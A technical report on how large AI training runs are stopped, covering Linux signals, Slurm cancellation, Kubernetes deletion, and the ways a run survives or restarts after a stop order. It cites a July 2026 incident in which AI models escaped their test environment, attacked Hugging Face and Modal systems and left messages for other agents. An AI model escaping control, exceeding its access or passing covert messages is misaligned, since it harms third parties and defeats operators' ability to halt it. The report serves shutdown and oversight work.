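# How large AI training runs are stopped: cluster schedulers, baseboard management controllers and the time each takes

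## What has to stop when a training run is stopped?

Developers train a large AI model by running one program on thousands of computers at once, usually for weeks or months. The computers exchange results over a fast network throughout the run, and none can make much progress without the others. To stop a run, operators have to get an order to every machine involved, check that each one has carried it out, and keep the run from restarting by itself. They do this routinely to replace broken hardware or fix a bug, and they also do it for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement-learning training on the latest models it meant to release (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

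The running example here is a cluster of 32,768 accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs or Google's TPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. The cluster has 4,096 nodes, which are servers with their own operating systems, and each holds eight accelerators. A training run that fills the cluster consists of 32,768 cooperating processes, one per accelerator. Engineers call these processes ranks and number them from 0 to 32,767.

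Clusters of this size exist, and so do larger ones. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and tests that used 98,000. A single run on more than 100,000 GPUs often spans several buildings, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025). *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI alongside Meta as companies racing to build clusters of that size.

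### One step of training

Training proceeds in steps. Each rank holds its part of the model and works on its own portion of the training data. It computes gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters that would make the model fit that portion better. The ranks then add up their gradients in a collective operation, an exchange of data that completes only when every rank in the group takes part. Each rank applies the total to its parameters, and the next step begins. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) explains that this kind of training is synchronous, so every rank must wait for the slowest one to finish the exchange before starting the next step. According to Salpekar and colleagues' figures, a normal step in Meta's large runs took about 20 seconds.

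Smaller exchanges also happen within each step, because a frontier model does not fit on one accelerator. Developers split individual layers across neighbouring accelerators and successive layers across groups of nodes, so the accelerators have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout the step.

When one process dies, its immediate partners soon reach an exchange that needs it, and they block there. Processes further away continue until they need something from a blocked one. The whole run halts no later than the gradient exchange at the end of the step. By Meta's figures, one dead process out of 32,768 halts the run in about 20 seconds.

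Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FailBench*, tested this on eight GPUs by killing one process under several ways of dividing the work. Without recovery software, all six arrangements in which the ranks depend on each other halted, and none resumed. The test was far smaller than a run on 32,768 GPUs, but the halt follows from how the exchange works, which does not change with size.

The other 32,767 processes stay alive. Each still holds its share of the model in accelerator memory and waits for an exchange that will never complete. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, has no built-in check for this and would hang indefinitely, according to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, an article from the makers of a widely used training framework. PyTorch therefore adds a watchdog, a thread in each process that keeps checking whether exchanges have finished. The current default limit is 10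 minutes for NCCL and 30 minutes for other communication libraries, as the manual page PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* states. After that PyTorch aborts the exchange and the process crashes. (A further thread can abort the process if the watchdog itself gets stuck, as PyTorch's list of settings shows.)

Aljbab and Barrak measured between 600 and 615 seconds from the kill to the first sign of failure in a surviving rank. When they changed the timeout to 30 or 120 seconds, detection took that long instead, so an operator can shorten the delay. The timeout is a backstop, since PyTorch should normally signal the other workers to shut down well before then if a process fails with an ordinary error. Even so, watchdog timeouts, which occur only after the full wait, made up 9% of the unexpected interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues recorded on 32,000 GPUs.

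Some developers build their runs to survive the loss of a rank. Meta's newer design divides a run into replicas of several thousand GPUs each, and when one replica fails, the others keep training. Aljbab and Barrak tested an asynchronous arrangement in which a central server waits five seconds for each worker and then proceeds with whatever has arrived. When it lost a worker, the run continued about 14% slower. Killing one node in runs like these stops only a fraction of the run. Removing one piece halts everything only in fully synchronous runs, so an operator needs to know how a run handles failures before relying on this method.

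### Four end states

"Stopped" can mean at least four things, and they leave very different possibilities open.

| End state | What holds | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | The run makes no progress | The processes are alive with the model in memory; the run may resume, or crash and restart |
| Terminated | None of the run's processes exist | The nodes are up and can start the same run again at once |
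| Powered off | The run's nodes have no main power | Someone can switch the nodes back on, or start the run on other nodes |
| Barred from restart | Nothing can start the run again without authorisation | Processes that are already running may carry on |

A halt is the weakest of these. With default settings, the processes crash after ten minutes, and a recovery loop (software that restarts a run automatically) may then bring the run back from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. A halt is also easy to miss. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training, describes runs that stop making progress without any obvious alert, leaving GPUs idle until someone discovers the problem. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and finishes a full analysis in under 5 seconds, even at 32,000 GPUs. An operator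 with a similar tool could confirm a halt in well under a minute.

Termination frees the accelerators' memory and releases the run's nodes. Powering off gives stronger assurance that the machines have stopped, because a server without main power can't compute, regardless of what its software was doing. Barring a restart is a matter of permissions and is independent of the other three. An operator can bar a restart while the run's processes are still working, or cut the power to all 4,096 nodes without barring a restart. A lasting stop requires barring a restart and either terminating the run or cutting the power.

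Checkpoints survive in all four states. Anyone who can copy them can continue the run on a different cluster, where the original operator's prohibition does not apply. OpenAI's response to the July attack therefore included quarantining the weights (the learned parameters) of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI says it is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

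The stop time runs from the decision to stop until the operator has confirmed a named end state on every node. If a kill order works on 99.9% of the 4,096 nodes, about four are still running. A node that is still running when the others have stopped is called a straggler, and a few stragglers can account for most of the stop time.

Stopping times in this report are measured from the decision to stop, so they exclude the time people take to decide, which can be long. For the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

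### How Linux ends a process

The operating system on each node, which is nearly always Linux on training clusters, ends the run there. Software ends a process by sending it a signal, a short message that the kernel (the core of the operating system) delivers. The Linux manual page *signal(7)* lists a default action for each signal, and the default for SIGTERM is to terminate the process.

SIGTERM is only a request. A program can replace the default action with its own code, and training programs often do, to save a checkpoint and close files before exiting. A program can also ignore the signal. According to Debian's copy of the manual, a process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The same is true of SIGSTOP, which freezes a process until another signal, SIGCONT, resumes it. Freezing ranks halts a run and keeps its processes in place, which is useful for an investigation but doesn't guarantee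 that the run stays stopped.

The usual practice is to send SIGTERM, wait for a grace period, and then send SIGKILL to any processes still running. SIGKILL is needed because cleanup code can fail in ways peculiar to distributed training. PyTorch describes one case in which a rank hits an error, its error handler starts another collective operation, and the handler hangs because the other ranks are not taking part. A checkpoint routine that runs on SIGTERM can hang in the same way if some ranks have already exited, and the grace period then passes with nothing saved.

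Even SIGKILL does not always stop a process immediately. A process waiting for data from a disk or a response from a device may be in uninterruptible sleep, a state the kernel uses when breaking off midway could leave a driver or file system inconsistent. A SIGKILL sent during this time stays pending until the wait ends, normally within milliseconds. If a network file system has stopped responding or an accelerator's driver has locked up, the wait may never end, and the process then remains until someone restarts the node.

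It is hard to say how often this would happen across 4,096 nodes at the moment of a stop, because the nearest evidence is indirect. Kernel faults caused 39 (5.8%) of the interruptions to Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and Salpekar and colleagues write that such faults, lockups and system hangs were typically transient and that rebooting the affected servers resolved them. These figures cover failures during normal training and don't measure how many processes survived a SIGKILL, but they do show that a cluster this large regularly contains nodes on which only a reboot helps.

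### Runs with more than one part

The training runs described so far are single jobs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, usually requires several jobs. The learner computes the gradients and updates the model, much as described above. Generation workers run copies of the model to produce the attempts, and receive new weights from the learner at intervals. Tasks that involve tools, such as writing and running code, also need sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the model's actions.

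Developers often run these parts as separate jobs, sometimes on separate clusters. Killing the learner then ends the training but can leave the model running, because the generation workers still have their copy of the weights. Depending on how the developer wrote them, the workers may block when no update arrives, or they may keep working through tasks and sending commands to the sandboxes. If the operator is stopping the run to save money, the workers left running are a minor expense. If the operator is stopping it because of something the model is doing, stopping the generation workers and sandboxes is more urgent than stopping the learner.

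The July attack took place during evaluations, so an order to stop a learner would not have ended it. On July 19 OpenAI began stopping the active evaluation runs. By then the models' agents had executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. They had also left messages on an internal package server, where agents working on separate tasks found them. Terminating every process on OpenAI's own machines would not have removed code already running on other companies' machines, or messages stored outside the run. To stop a reinforcement-learning run, an operator therefore needs a list of every job that holds the weights and every system that the model's tools can reach, and this list is much easier to draw up beforehand.

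### What an abrupt stop costs

A SIGKILL or a power cut throws away the work done since the last checkpoint. If the example cluster saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and the order can come at any moment, the average loss is half an interval, or 15 minutes. Across the cluster's 32,768 accelerators, that is 8,192 accelerator-hours on average and 16,384 at worst. The average loss is 0.017% of a 60-day run.

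Hardware faults already cause the same kind of loss several times a day, so an operator who hesitates to kill a run for fear of wasting work is worrying about a routine loss. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean nine or ten a day on the example cluster. Meta's job lost only 3 to 5% of its GPU time to recovering from them. If Meta's servers also held eight GPUs each, that is roughly five to eight minutes per interruption, including the restart, so Meta must have been losing much less than 15 minutes of work each time. The figure of 8,192 accelerator-hours is therefore probably high for a well-run cluster.

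Saving a checkpoint first avoids nearly all of the loss but delays the stop. In Aljbab and Barrak's tests, an emergency save took about 0.9 seconds, though each rank saved only 205 megabytes, far less than a frontier run has to store. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on why the run has to stop.

### Two routes to every node

An operator can reach all these processes in two ways. The usual way is through a scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which assigns nodes to jobs and starts and stops the jobs. The scheduler's central services (the control plane) send the order to a program on each node (the node agent), which signals the processes there. This terminates the processes, but it depends on the node's operating system working properly. The second way, out-of-band management, bypasses the operating system. The order travels over a separate management network to the baseboard management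 controller (BMC), a small computer on each server's board that can switch off the main power even when a process is stuck in uninterruptible sleep. Neither method by itself prevents the run from restarting.

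## What happens when an operator cancels a Slurm job?

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that runs jobs from a queue. Nvidia says that more than half of the top 100 supercomputers on the TOP500 list use it, and that foundation model developers use it to manage training and inference. Slurm's developers founded SchedMD in 2010 to support it. Nvidia announced on December 15, 2025 that it had bought SchedMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025).

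Some specialists fear that Nvidia will favour its own hardware in future Slurm updates, according to the OECD's *Nvidia's Acquisition of SchedMD Raises Concerns Over Fair Access* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. This mainly concerns competition and so far matters little for stopping runs. Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral, so operators can still read the code that ends a job and keep using a version they have tested.

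### Jobs, steps and the programs behind them

Slurm has a central controller, slurmctld, and an agent on each node, slurmd. A user normally submits a job as a batch script, a shell script that Slurm runs on the first node of the job's allocation, the set of nodes the job holds. The script uses the command `srun` to launch the training program on all of these nodes, and each use of `srun` creates a step. On each node, a process called slurmstepd starts and monitors that node's share of the step.

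On the example cluster, the run is one job allocated 4,096 nodes. Its main step has 32,768 ranks under 4,096 supervisors, and the batch script is another step on the first node.

### From one command to 4,096 nodes

To cancel job 1234, the operator types `scancel 1234`. The controller first checks whether that user has permission. The job's owner and the root user can cancel it. On clusters with Slurm's accounting database, coordinators of the job's account and users with Slurm's operator or administrator role can also cancel it, according to ManKier's *scancel*, an online copy of the manual for version 26.05. Anyone else gets an error message and the job keeps running, so a safety team that may have to stop other people's runs needs one of these roles in advance.

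The controller then marks the job as completing, meaning that it is ending but some nodes may still have processes to clear. This takes very little time. In a controller log that Markuske (2020) posted in *Users can't scancel*, the entry for the kill signal came one millisecond after the request to cancel a single-node job. According to comments in Slurm's source code, the controller hands the task of sending the signal to a separate agent for larger jobs, so that its other work doesn't have to wait.

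The controller sends the order to a few nodes and gives each a list of other nodes to pass it to. Those nodes divide their lists in the same way, so the order spreads through a tree. The TreeWidth setting fixes how many nodes each one contacts. Its default is 16, according to ManKier's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's configuration file.

At that width the controller reaches 16 nodes directly, and they reach 16 × 16 = 256 more, which leaves 3,824 of the 4,096 nodes for the third level. Three full levels hold 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,368 nodes, so the example cluster only just fits. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight per node has 12,500 nodes, and would need either a fourth level or a TreeWidth of at least 23 to stay at three.

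Some cloud clusters don't use the tree because their nodes don't know one another's addresses. For these clusters, SchedMD advises setting TreeWidth to at least the number of nodes (quoted in jose, 2021, *2 nodes being randomly set to "not responding"*). The controller then contacts every node itself, so no node depends on another to pass on the order, but the controller has much more work to do.

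### When a node inside the tree is dead

A cluster this size nearly always has a few broken nodes, and some of them may be nodes that relay the order to others. If one of the 16 nodes at the top is dead, it can't pass the order to the 255 nodes below it. A dead node at the next level cuts off 14 or 15 nodes.

In *forward.c*, Slurm's source file for passing messages down the tree, Auble had the sender mark a dead node as failed, abandon that branch and contact the remaining nodes in it directly. The sender contacts them in parallel, so if several are dead, their timeouts overlap instead of adding up. Slurm allows 2 seconds by default for opening a connection, so a node that is plainly dead should delay those below it by only a few seconds. A node that accepts the message and then hangs can cause a longer delay, because the sender waits for a reply until it reaches the limit for a round trip,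 which is 10 seconds by default.

The node just above the dead one sends the replacement messages, and it may have network trouble of its own. In a 2019 mailing-list thread, *Nodes not responding... how does slurm track it?*, an administrator investigating why machines kept dropping out thought that if an apparently healthy node can't reach 20 others, Slurm lists all 20 as not responding. He was describing routine status checks, which use the same tree as cancellation messages.

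If a node's slurmd doesn't respond for 300 seconds, the controller marks the node as down. This only changes the controller's records, so training processes on the node may still be running. In a synchronous run they can't make progress without the other ranks, but a generation worker in a reinforcement-learning run might carry on by itself. An operator therefore has to count every down node as a straggler until someone has checked it.

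### The sequence on each node

When the order reaches a node, slurmd goes through six steps, which SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* lists:

1. It sends SIGCONT and SIGTERM to the job's processes.
2. If any of them are still running, it waits for a grace period, KillWait, which is 30 seconds by default.
3. It sends SIGKILL to those that remain.
4. It waits for all of them to end.
5. It runs the epilog, an optional script that administrators write to clean up after jobs.
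6. It tells the controller that the epilog has finished.

Slurm sends SIGCONT because a suspended process can't act on SIGTERM until it resumes. An operator may have suspended the job with `scontrol suspend`, which sends a stop request and, two seconds later by default, SIGSTOP. A suspended job keeps its GPUs. Early versions of Slurm had no grace period and sent SIGKILL immediately. Jette, one of the developers, added the longer sequence of signals.

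KillWait is an upper limit on the wait. If all the ranks exit two seconds after SIGTERM, the node moves on after two seconds. Ranks that save a checkpoint on SIGTERM have to finish within the default 30 seconds, or SIGKILL will interrupt the save. Administrators can raise the limit to as much as 65,533 seconds, about 18 hours, but the job then takes longer to stop whenever a rank ignores SIGTERM. The configuration file may not list default values, but `scontrol show config` shows a cluster's actual settings.

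The signals can only reach processes that Slurm tracks. By default on Linux, it tracks them with cgroups, a kernel feature that keeps a process and all its descendants in one group. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* strongly recommends cgroups because, with the older methods, Slurm can lose track of a process that changes its process group or whose parent exits. That process would keep running after the whole sequence of signals, and Slurm would still report a clean finish.

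The epilog can also make a node look as if it is still running the job. Slurm sets no time limit on the epilog script by default, so if the script hangs, the node stays in the completing state after the last rank has exited. If a time limit is set and the script exceeds it, Slurm drains the node, meaning it assigns no new jobs there. An operator who sees a node completing for several minutes therefore has to check the node itself to learn whether a rank or a script is causing the delay.

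If the final report gets lost too, the controller sends the termination order again, according to a comment in Slurm's source code. The job leaves the completing state only when the controller has accounted for all the job's nodes.

### Processes that outlast SIGKILL

rvasquez2 (2022), in *Job not ending with signals*, gave SchedMD a log of what happens when step 4 fails. It is support ticket 14265, from Dow Chemical, and concerns a job on a node named gpu7. The job had reached its time limit, and the signals that followed were the same as for a cancellation.

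Slurm sent SIGTERM at 15:34:03 and SIGKILL 29 seconds later, at 15:34:32. The processes still didn't end. At 15:35:33, 90 seconds after the SIGTERM, Slurm stopped trying and logged that it had terminated the supervisor "due to job not ending with signals".

That last minute comes from a setting called UnkillableStepTimeout. Its default is 60 seconds or five times the limit for a message's round trip, whichever is longer. If that limit is also left at its default, the result is 60 seconds. When that time runs out, Slurm drains the node. Albert Gil, who answered the ticket for SchedMD, assumed that this had happened to gpu7, but the customer never confirmed it.

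At 15:35:33, Slurm terminated its own supervisor, not the job's processes. Nothing in the sequence after SIGKILL can end those processes, so they may have stayed on the node for hours afterwards. Draining the node keeps new jobs off it but doesn't remove the old processes. The remedy is to restart the node, through its operating system if that still works and otherwise through its BMC.

According to Gil, processes in this condition are most typically in uninterruptible sleep because of a network file system problem. Training jobs are exposed to this because their ranks read data from shared storage throughout the run and write large checkpoints to it. If the program saves a checkpoint on SIGTERM, cancelling the job makes thousands of ranks write at once, so storage may be at its slowest when SIGKILL arrives 30 seconds later.

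A hung driver can cause the same problem, because the kernel needs the drivers to release a dead rank's accelerator memory and the memory its network cards were using.

Driver faults usually affect one node at a time, but all 4,096 nodes may depend on the same file system. A storage failure could therefore leave hundreds or thousands of stragglers where an operator expected four or five. The risk is worth planning for, but its likelihood can't be estimated from SchedMD's public tracker, because no ticket there, including this one, gives a rate for such failures on AI clusters.

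Nodes drained for this reason carry the note "Kill task failed", and `sinfo -R` lists them. After a stop order, that list is the first place to look for nodes that may still be running job processes. In *How to update UnkillableStepTimeout?*, wkudo (2025) reported nodes that kept draining with this note as jobs were finishing, and was considering raising the timeout from 60 to 120 seconds to give storage more time. In a mailing-list exchange with Ole (2024), Christopher Samuel wrote that his site used a timeout well above the old recommended maximum, which he recalled as 127 or perhaps 256 seconds, without apparent problems.

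A longer timeout makes sense for everyday work because many of these processes end once the storage recovers, and the node stays in service. In an emergency stop, however, it means Slurm takes longer to flag the nodes where SIGKILL has failed. An operator who keeps the longer timeout can check for surviving processes separately instead of waiting for Slurm to flag those nodes.

### Sending SIGKILL at once

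An operator who doesn't want to wait for the grace period can run `scancel --signal=KILL 1234`, which kills the job's steps immediately. This doesn't cancel the job, which keeps its allocation, so the operator then has to run a plain `scancel 1234`. The second command also skips the grace period, because there are no processes left to wait for.

This saves at most KillWait, which is 30 seconds by default. It saves almost nothing if the ranks exit promptly on SIGTERM, but they often won't if the run has already halted. Most training programs are written in Python, which runs a program's own signal handlers only when control returns to the interpreter. A rank stuck inside a communication library, waiting for a collective operation, never returns control. If its developers replaced the default SIGTERM action with their own handler, it will keep running for the full 30 seconds.

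Sending SIGKILL immediately skips everything the program would have done on SIGTERM, including saving any final checkpoint. It can also cut off a save already in progress, so the operator should check that the previous checkpoint is intact before deleting anything. The `--hurry` option makes Slurm skip copying data out of the burst buffer, a layer of fast temporary storage on some clusters, so any data waiting there may be lost.

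The manual is inconsistent about whether `--signal=KILL` sends SIGKILL to the batch script. One passage implies that it does, while another states that a command with `--signal` doesn't signal the script unless the operator adds `--batch`. If the script survives, it may launch the training program again before the second command arrives. The behavior is worth testing on a small job first.

### What can start the work again

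`scancel 1234` cancels the whole job, but `scancel 1234.0` cancels only its first `srun` step and leaves the allocation and the batch script in place. Many batch scripts contain a loop that calls `srun` again whenever the training program exits with an error. Cancelling only the step triggers this loop, and all 32,768 ranks may be running again within minutes.

By default, Slurm may also requeue a batch job, returning it to the queue to run again, after a node fails or a higher-priority job takes its nodes. Cancelling the job doesn't trigger this, but stopping it by other means can. If an operator stops the run by cutting the power to one node, the controller marks the node as down after 300 seconds and may requeue the job, which by default has to wait another 120 seconds before it can start. If the cluster has a spare node, the run could restart about seven minutes after the operator stopped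 it.

Whether the requeue happens is hard to predict. An administrator in the 2026 thread *Jobs canceling when nodes become unreachable* wanted his jobs requeued after brief outages, but Slurm sometimes cancelled them instead. Slurm limits automatic requeues to five by default. After that it holds the job, which stays in the queue but can't start until someone releases it. According to documentation from CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, Slurm also holds a job when its prolog, a preparation script, fails on a node. Administrators can turn that hold off.

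Other jobs may be queued to continue the cancelled job's training run. Clusters often limit how long a job may run, so developers of long runs submit a chain of jobs in advance, each continuing from the last checkpoint. If a job in the chain has the dependency `afterany`, it becomes eligible to start when its predecessor ends for any reason, including cancellation.

A job array, a set of similar jobs submitted together, can work the same way if the developer allows only one element to run at a time. `scancel 1237_4` cancels element 4 and lets the next one start, while `scancel 1237` normally cancels the whole array. Slurm can also run recurring jobs from a timetable called scrontab, and some clusters require the extra option `--cron` to cancel these jobs.

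A developer can submit a run with several parts, such as a learner and its generation workers, as one heterogeneous job, whose components use different kinds of nodes. Cancelling component zero ends the whole job, but cancelling any other component after the job has started ends only that one. If the parts are separate jobs, `scancel` can select them by user, account, name or partition (a group of nodes with its own queue). The `--ctld` option cancels every match with a single request to the controller. According to the manual, operators should not call `scancel` in a loop, because too many requests can slow the controller until it stops responding.

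### Holding the queue

To keep work from restarting, the operator should block new starts before cancelling anything. The batch script also receives SIGTERM, and a script with code to handle it has up to 30 seconds to submit a successor. These commands block new work at different points:

| Command | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `scontrol hold 1235` | The start of one waiting job | All other jobs and new submissions |
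| `scontrol update PartitionName=train State=DOWN` | Every start in the partition | New submissions, which wait in the queue |
| `scontrol update PartitionName=train State=INACTIVE` | Starts and submissions in the partition | Other partitions that include the same nodes |
| `scontrol update NodeName=node[0001-4096] State=DRAIN Reason="stop order"` | New jobs on these nodes from any partition | The same run on other nodes |
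| `sacctmgr modify account rl set GrpSubmitJobs=0` | New submissions under the account `rl` | Jobs already in the queue, and other accounts |

None of them affects a running job, which can keep launching steps inside its allocation. The account limit works only if administrators have configured Slurm to enforce such limits.

For the example cluster, a sensible order is to set the partition to INACTIVE, drain the nodes if they also belong to other partitions, and then cancel the running job. `scancel --state=PENDING --partition=train` cancels the jobs still waiting in the queue. If the operator expects to resume the run later, they can use `scontrol requeuehold 1234` instead of cancelling the job. This ends the running job and puts it back in the queue on hold, provided it is a batch job that Slurm is allowed to requeue.

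Any Slurm administrator can undo these commands as quickly as another entered them. Anyone with root access to the nodes can also log in and start the training program without going through Slurm. To prevent a restart, the operator therefore also has to control who has either kind of access.

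## What happens when a training job on Kubernetes is deleted?

Kubernetes is an open-source scheduler that runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Google engineers first built it to run services such as websites, and many companies now also use it to train models. To stop a run, an operator changes the job's record, and other programs in the cluster detect the change and act on it. This differs from Slurm, where the operator sends an order to end the job.

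### Desired state

A Kubernetes user describes what should be running, and the control plane stores this description as an object. Loops called controllers then watch the cluster's state and make changes to bring it closer to the description, according to Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager*, the manual page for the program that contains most of them. Controllers, users and nodes all read and change objects through one service, the API server.

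A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, and it holds one or more containers on a single node. The kubelet, Kubernetes' node agent, starts and stops these containers. On the example cluster, each node has one pod containing eight ranks, so the run consists of 4,096 pods.

Developers create a Job, an object that specifies 4,096 pods, and the Job controller creates them. If an operator deletes one pod, the controller starts another because the Job still specifies 4,096. Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the manual page for this object, describes the same response whether a pod fails or someone deletes it.

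By default, a Job allows six retries before it fails for good, and the controller waits longer before each one (10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to six minutes). Deleted pods normally count as failures, so an operator who deletes hundreds of pods from a Job with default settings may end the run. However, the example cluster can expect nine or ten interruptions a day, which would use up six retries within the first day, so the developer of a long run has to raise the limit or put another controller above the Job to restart it.

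JobSet is an add-on that manages a group of Jobs as a unit and is meant for AI training, among other uses, according to Kubernetes' *JobSet*. When one of the Jobs fails, JobSet by default restarts the whole set, up to a maximum number of times that the developer chooses (Kubernetes, *Failure Policy*). Developers can set each Job's retries to zero so that any failure triggers this restart. Deleting a single pod from such a run would halt it briefly and then restart all 4,096 pods from the last checkpoint.

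Killing the training program directly on a node doesn't bypass the controllers either. If the pod's restart policy is `OnFailure`, the kubelet restarts the container on the same node.

### Finding the right object

To stop the run, the operator has to delete or pause the top-level object. The tools the developer used determine which object that is. Kubeflow Trainer, a toolkit for training jobs, normally builds a JobSet. Kueue is an add-on that queues jobs, and Volcano is a separate batch scheduler with its own kind of Job.

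| Tool | Object to delete | How to pause the run instead | If the operator deletes only the pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | The Job | Set `suspend` to true on the Job | The Job controller creates new ones until the retries run out |
| JobSet | The JobSet | Set `suspend` to true on the JobSet | A Job replaces its pods, or fails and may restart the whole set |
| Kubeflow Trainer | The TrainJob | Set `suspend` to true on the TrainJob | As for a JobSet |
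| Kueue | The Job, JobSet or other object that the user submitted | Set `active` to false on Kueue's Workload object | The submitted object's own controller replaces them |
| Volcano | The Volcano Job | Run `vcctl job suspend` | Depends on the job's policies, which often restart the whole job |

An operator who doesn't know how a developer built a run can find out from any of its pods. Each pod's record contains an owner reference, which names the object that created the pod. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows how to display these references with the command-line tool `kubectl`. A Job may own the pod, a JobSet may own the Job, and a TrainJob may own the JobSet, so the operator follows the references until they reach an object with no owner.

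Some companies also keep their object definitions in a code repository and use a tool such as Argo CD to recreate anything missing from the cluster. Owner references don't reveal such a tool, so the operator has to know about it and turn off its automatic syncing before deleting anything.

### Suspending a run

This command suspends a Job named `run-1`:

`kubectl patch job/run-1 --type=strategic --patch '{"spec":{"suspend":true}}'`

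The Job controller then deletes the Job's active pods and creates no more. It waits indefinitely for someone to set the field back to false (Kubernetes, 2021). Kubernetes' *JobSet API* states that the same field suspends all the Jobs in a JobSet.

Suspending a Kubernetes Job, unlike using `scontrol suspend` in Slurm, ends its processes after the usual SIGTERM and grace period. The Job's record remains, so the developer can resume the run later from a checkpoint.

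Anyone with permission to edit the Job can also resume it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2232*, the design proposal for the `suspend` field, mentions that administrators may want to restrict who can change it. They can do so with a webhook, a separate service that the API server calls before it accepts a change. If the webhook let only a safety team set `suspend` back to false, nobody else could resume a suspended Job. The developer could still create a new Job from the same file, so the webhook would have to check new Jobs as well.

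Kueue uses the `suspend` field to queue jobs. *Adding a suspend field to the dask operator*, kannon92's request for another tool to support the field, describes it as a possible entry point for queueing. Kueue keeps a job suspended until there is room for it, then sets the field to false. If someone suspends a job that Kueue has already admitted, Kueue is therefore likely to start it again. Setting `active` to false on the Workload, the record that Kueue keeps for each job, avoids this.

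### Deleting the Job and its pods

Deleting a Job should also delete its pods, a process that Kubernetes' developers call cascading deletion. A component called the garbage collector finds the pods through their owner references and requests their deletion. There are three modes, which Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* sets out:

| Mode | The Job's record | The Job's pods |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Disappears at once | The garbage collector deletes them afterwards |
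| Foreground | Stays until the pods have gone | The garbage collector deletes them first |
| Orphan | Disappears | They keep running |

`kubectl delete job run-1` uses background mode, so the Job disappears from the list immediately, while most of its 32,768 ranks may still be training. Adding `--cascade=foreground` keeps the Job visible until its pods are gone, which helps an operator confirm the stop. The Job can still disappear before a pod that the garbage collector hasn't yet recorded, for example because a controller created it during the deletion, so the operator should still list the pods at the end.

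Orphan mode is dangerous in an emergency-stop script. According to Kubernetes, orphaning is the default deletion policy for Jobs that users create directly. `kubectl` overrides this default, but a script that calls the API without naming a mode may still use it. Such a script could delete the Job in a fraction of a second, report success and leave the entire run running. Its author should set the mode explicitly and test the script on a small Job.

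Finalizers can also delay a deletion. These are markers on an object that make the API server keep its record until some cleanup has finished. The API server marks the object for deletion and replies "Accepted", but the record stays until a controller removes the last finalizer, as Kubernetes' *Finalizers* explains. If that controller has crashed, the record can stay indefinitely.

A finalizer matters most when it is on the Job itself. In background mode, the garbage collector starts deleting the pods only after the Job's record is gone, so the ranks can keep training after someone has requested the Job's deletion. A finalizer on a pod is less of a problem, because the kubelet ends the pod's processes anyway and only the record remains. An operator can remove a finalizer by hand, but the Kubernetes documentation advises against this unless they know its purpose and have done the cleanup another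 way. In an emergency, it is quicker to leave the finalizer in place and delete the pods directly.

### The deletion of one pod

Once someone has requested a pod's deletion, these steps follow, according to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*:

1. The API server records the grace period and the time after which it will regard the pod as dead. The pod's status now appears as "Terminating".
2. The kubelet on the pod's node sees the change and begins the shutdown.
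3. If the developer defined a preStop hook, a command to run before shutdown, the kubelet runs it inside the container.
4. The container runtime, the program that manages containers on the node, sends SIGTERM to process 1 in each container.
5. When the grace period ends, the runtime sends SIGKILL to any processes still running.
6. The kubelet marks the pod as succeeded or failed and tells the API server to remove its record.

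The grace period is 30 seconds by default. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* notes that it runs in parallel with the preStop hook, so a hook that takes 25 seconds leaves the training program only five seconds to shut down. If the hook is still running when the grace period ends, the kubelet grants a one-time extension of two seconds. A pod with default settings should therefore receive SIGKILL no more than about 32 seconds after its kubelet detects the deletion.

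Slurm sends SIGTERM to all of a job's processes, but Kubernetes sends it only to process 1 in each container. In a training pod, process 1 is often a launcher that started the eight ranks. If the launcher doesn't pass the signal on, the ranks keep training until SIGKILL arrives. Linux also ignores a SIGTERM sent to process 1 unless the program has a handler for it. A program that exits immediately under Slurm can therefore run for the full 30 seconds under Kubernetes.

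Developers can specify a different stop signal in the container image, and they can run helper containers as sidecars, which receive their stop signal only after the main containers have ended. The final SIGKILL applies to all containers, but as in Slurm, a process in uninterruptible sleep survives it. The pod then usually stays in the Terminating state until someone restarts the node.

In an ordinary deletion, the kubelet removes a pod's record only after the pod's processes have ended. When the pod disappears from the list, the operator therefore has confirmation from the node that those processes have ended.

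### Grace periods set by the job's owner

In Kubernetes, the developer sets the grace period for each run in a field called `terminationGracePeriodSeconds`, whereas Slurm administrators set it for the whole cluster. A developer who wants plenty of time for a final checkpoint might enter 3,600 seconds.

The long grace period makes no difference if every rank exits promptly on SIGTERM, but if a rank has hung or its code ignores SIGTERM, its pod can keep running for an hour after the deletion. Suspending the Job doesn't stop the pod any sooner, because suspension respects the same grace period. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the shutdown begins again with the full grace period, so a restart after 59 minutes would extend the total wait to almost two hours.

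An operator can override the developer's setting when deleting pods:

`kubectl delete pods --selector=batch.kubernetes.io/job-name=run-1 --grace-period=1`

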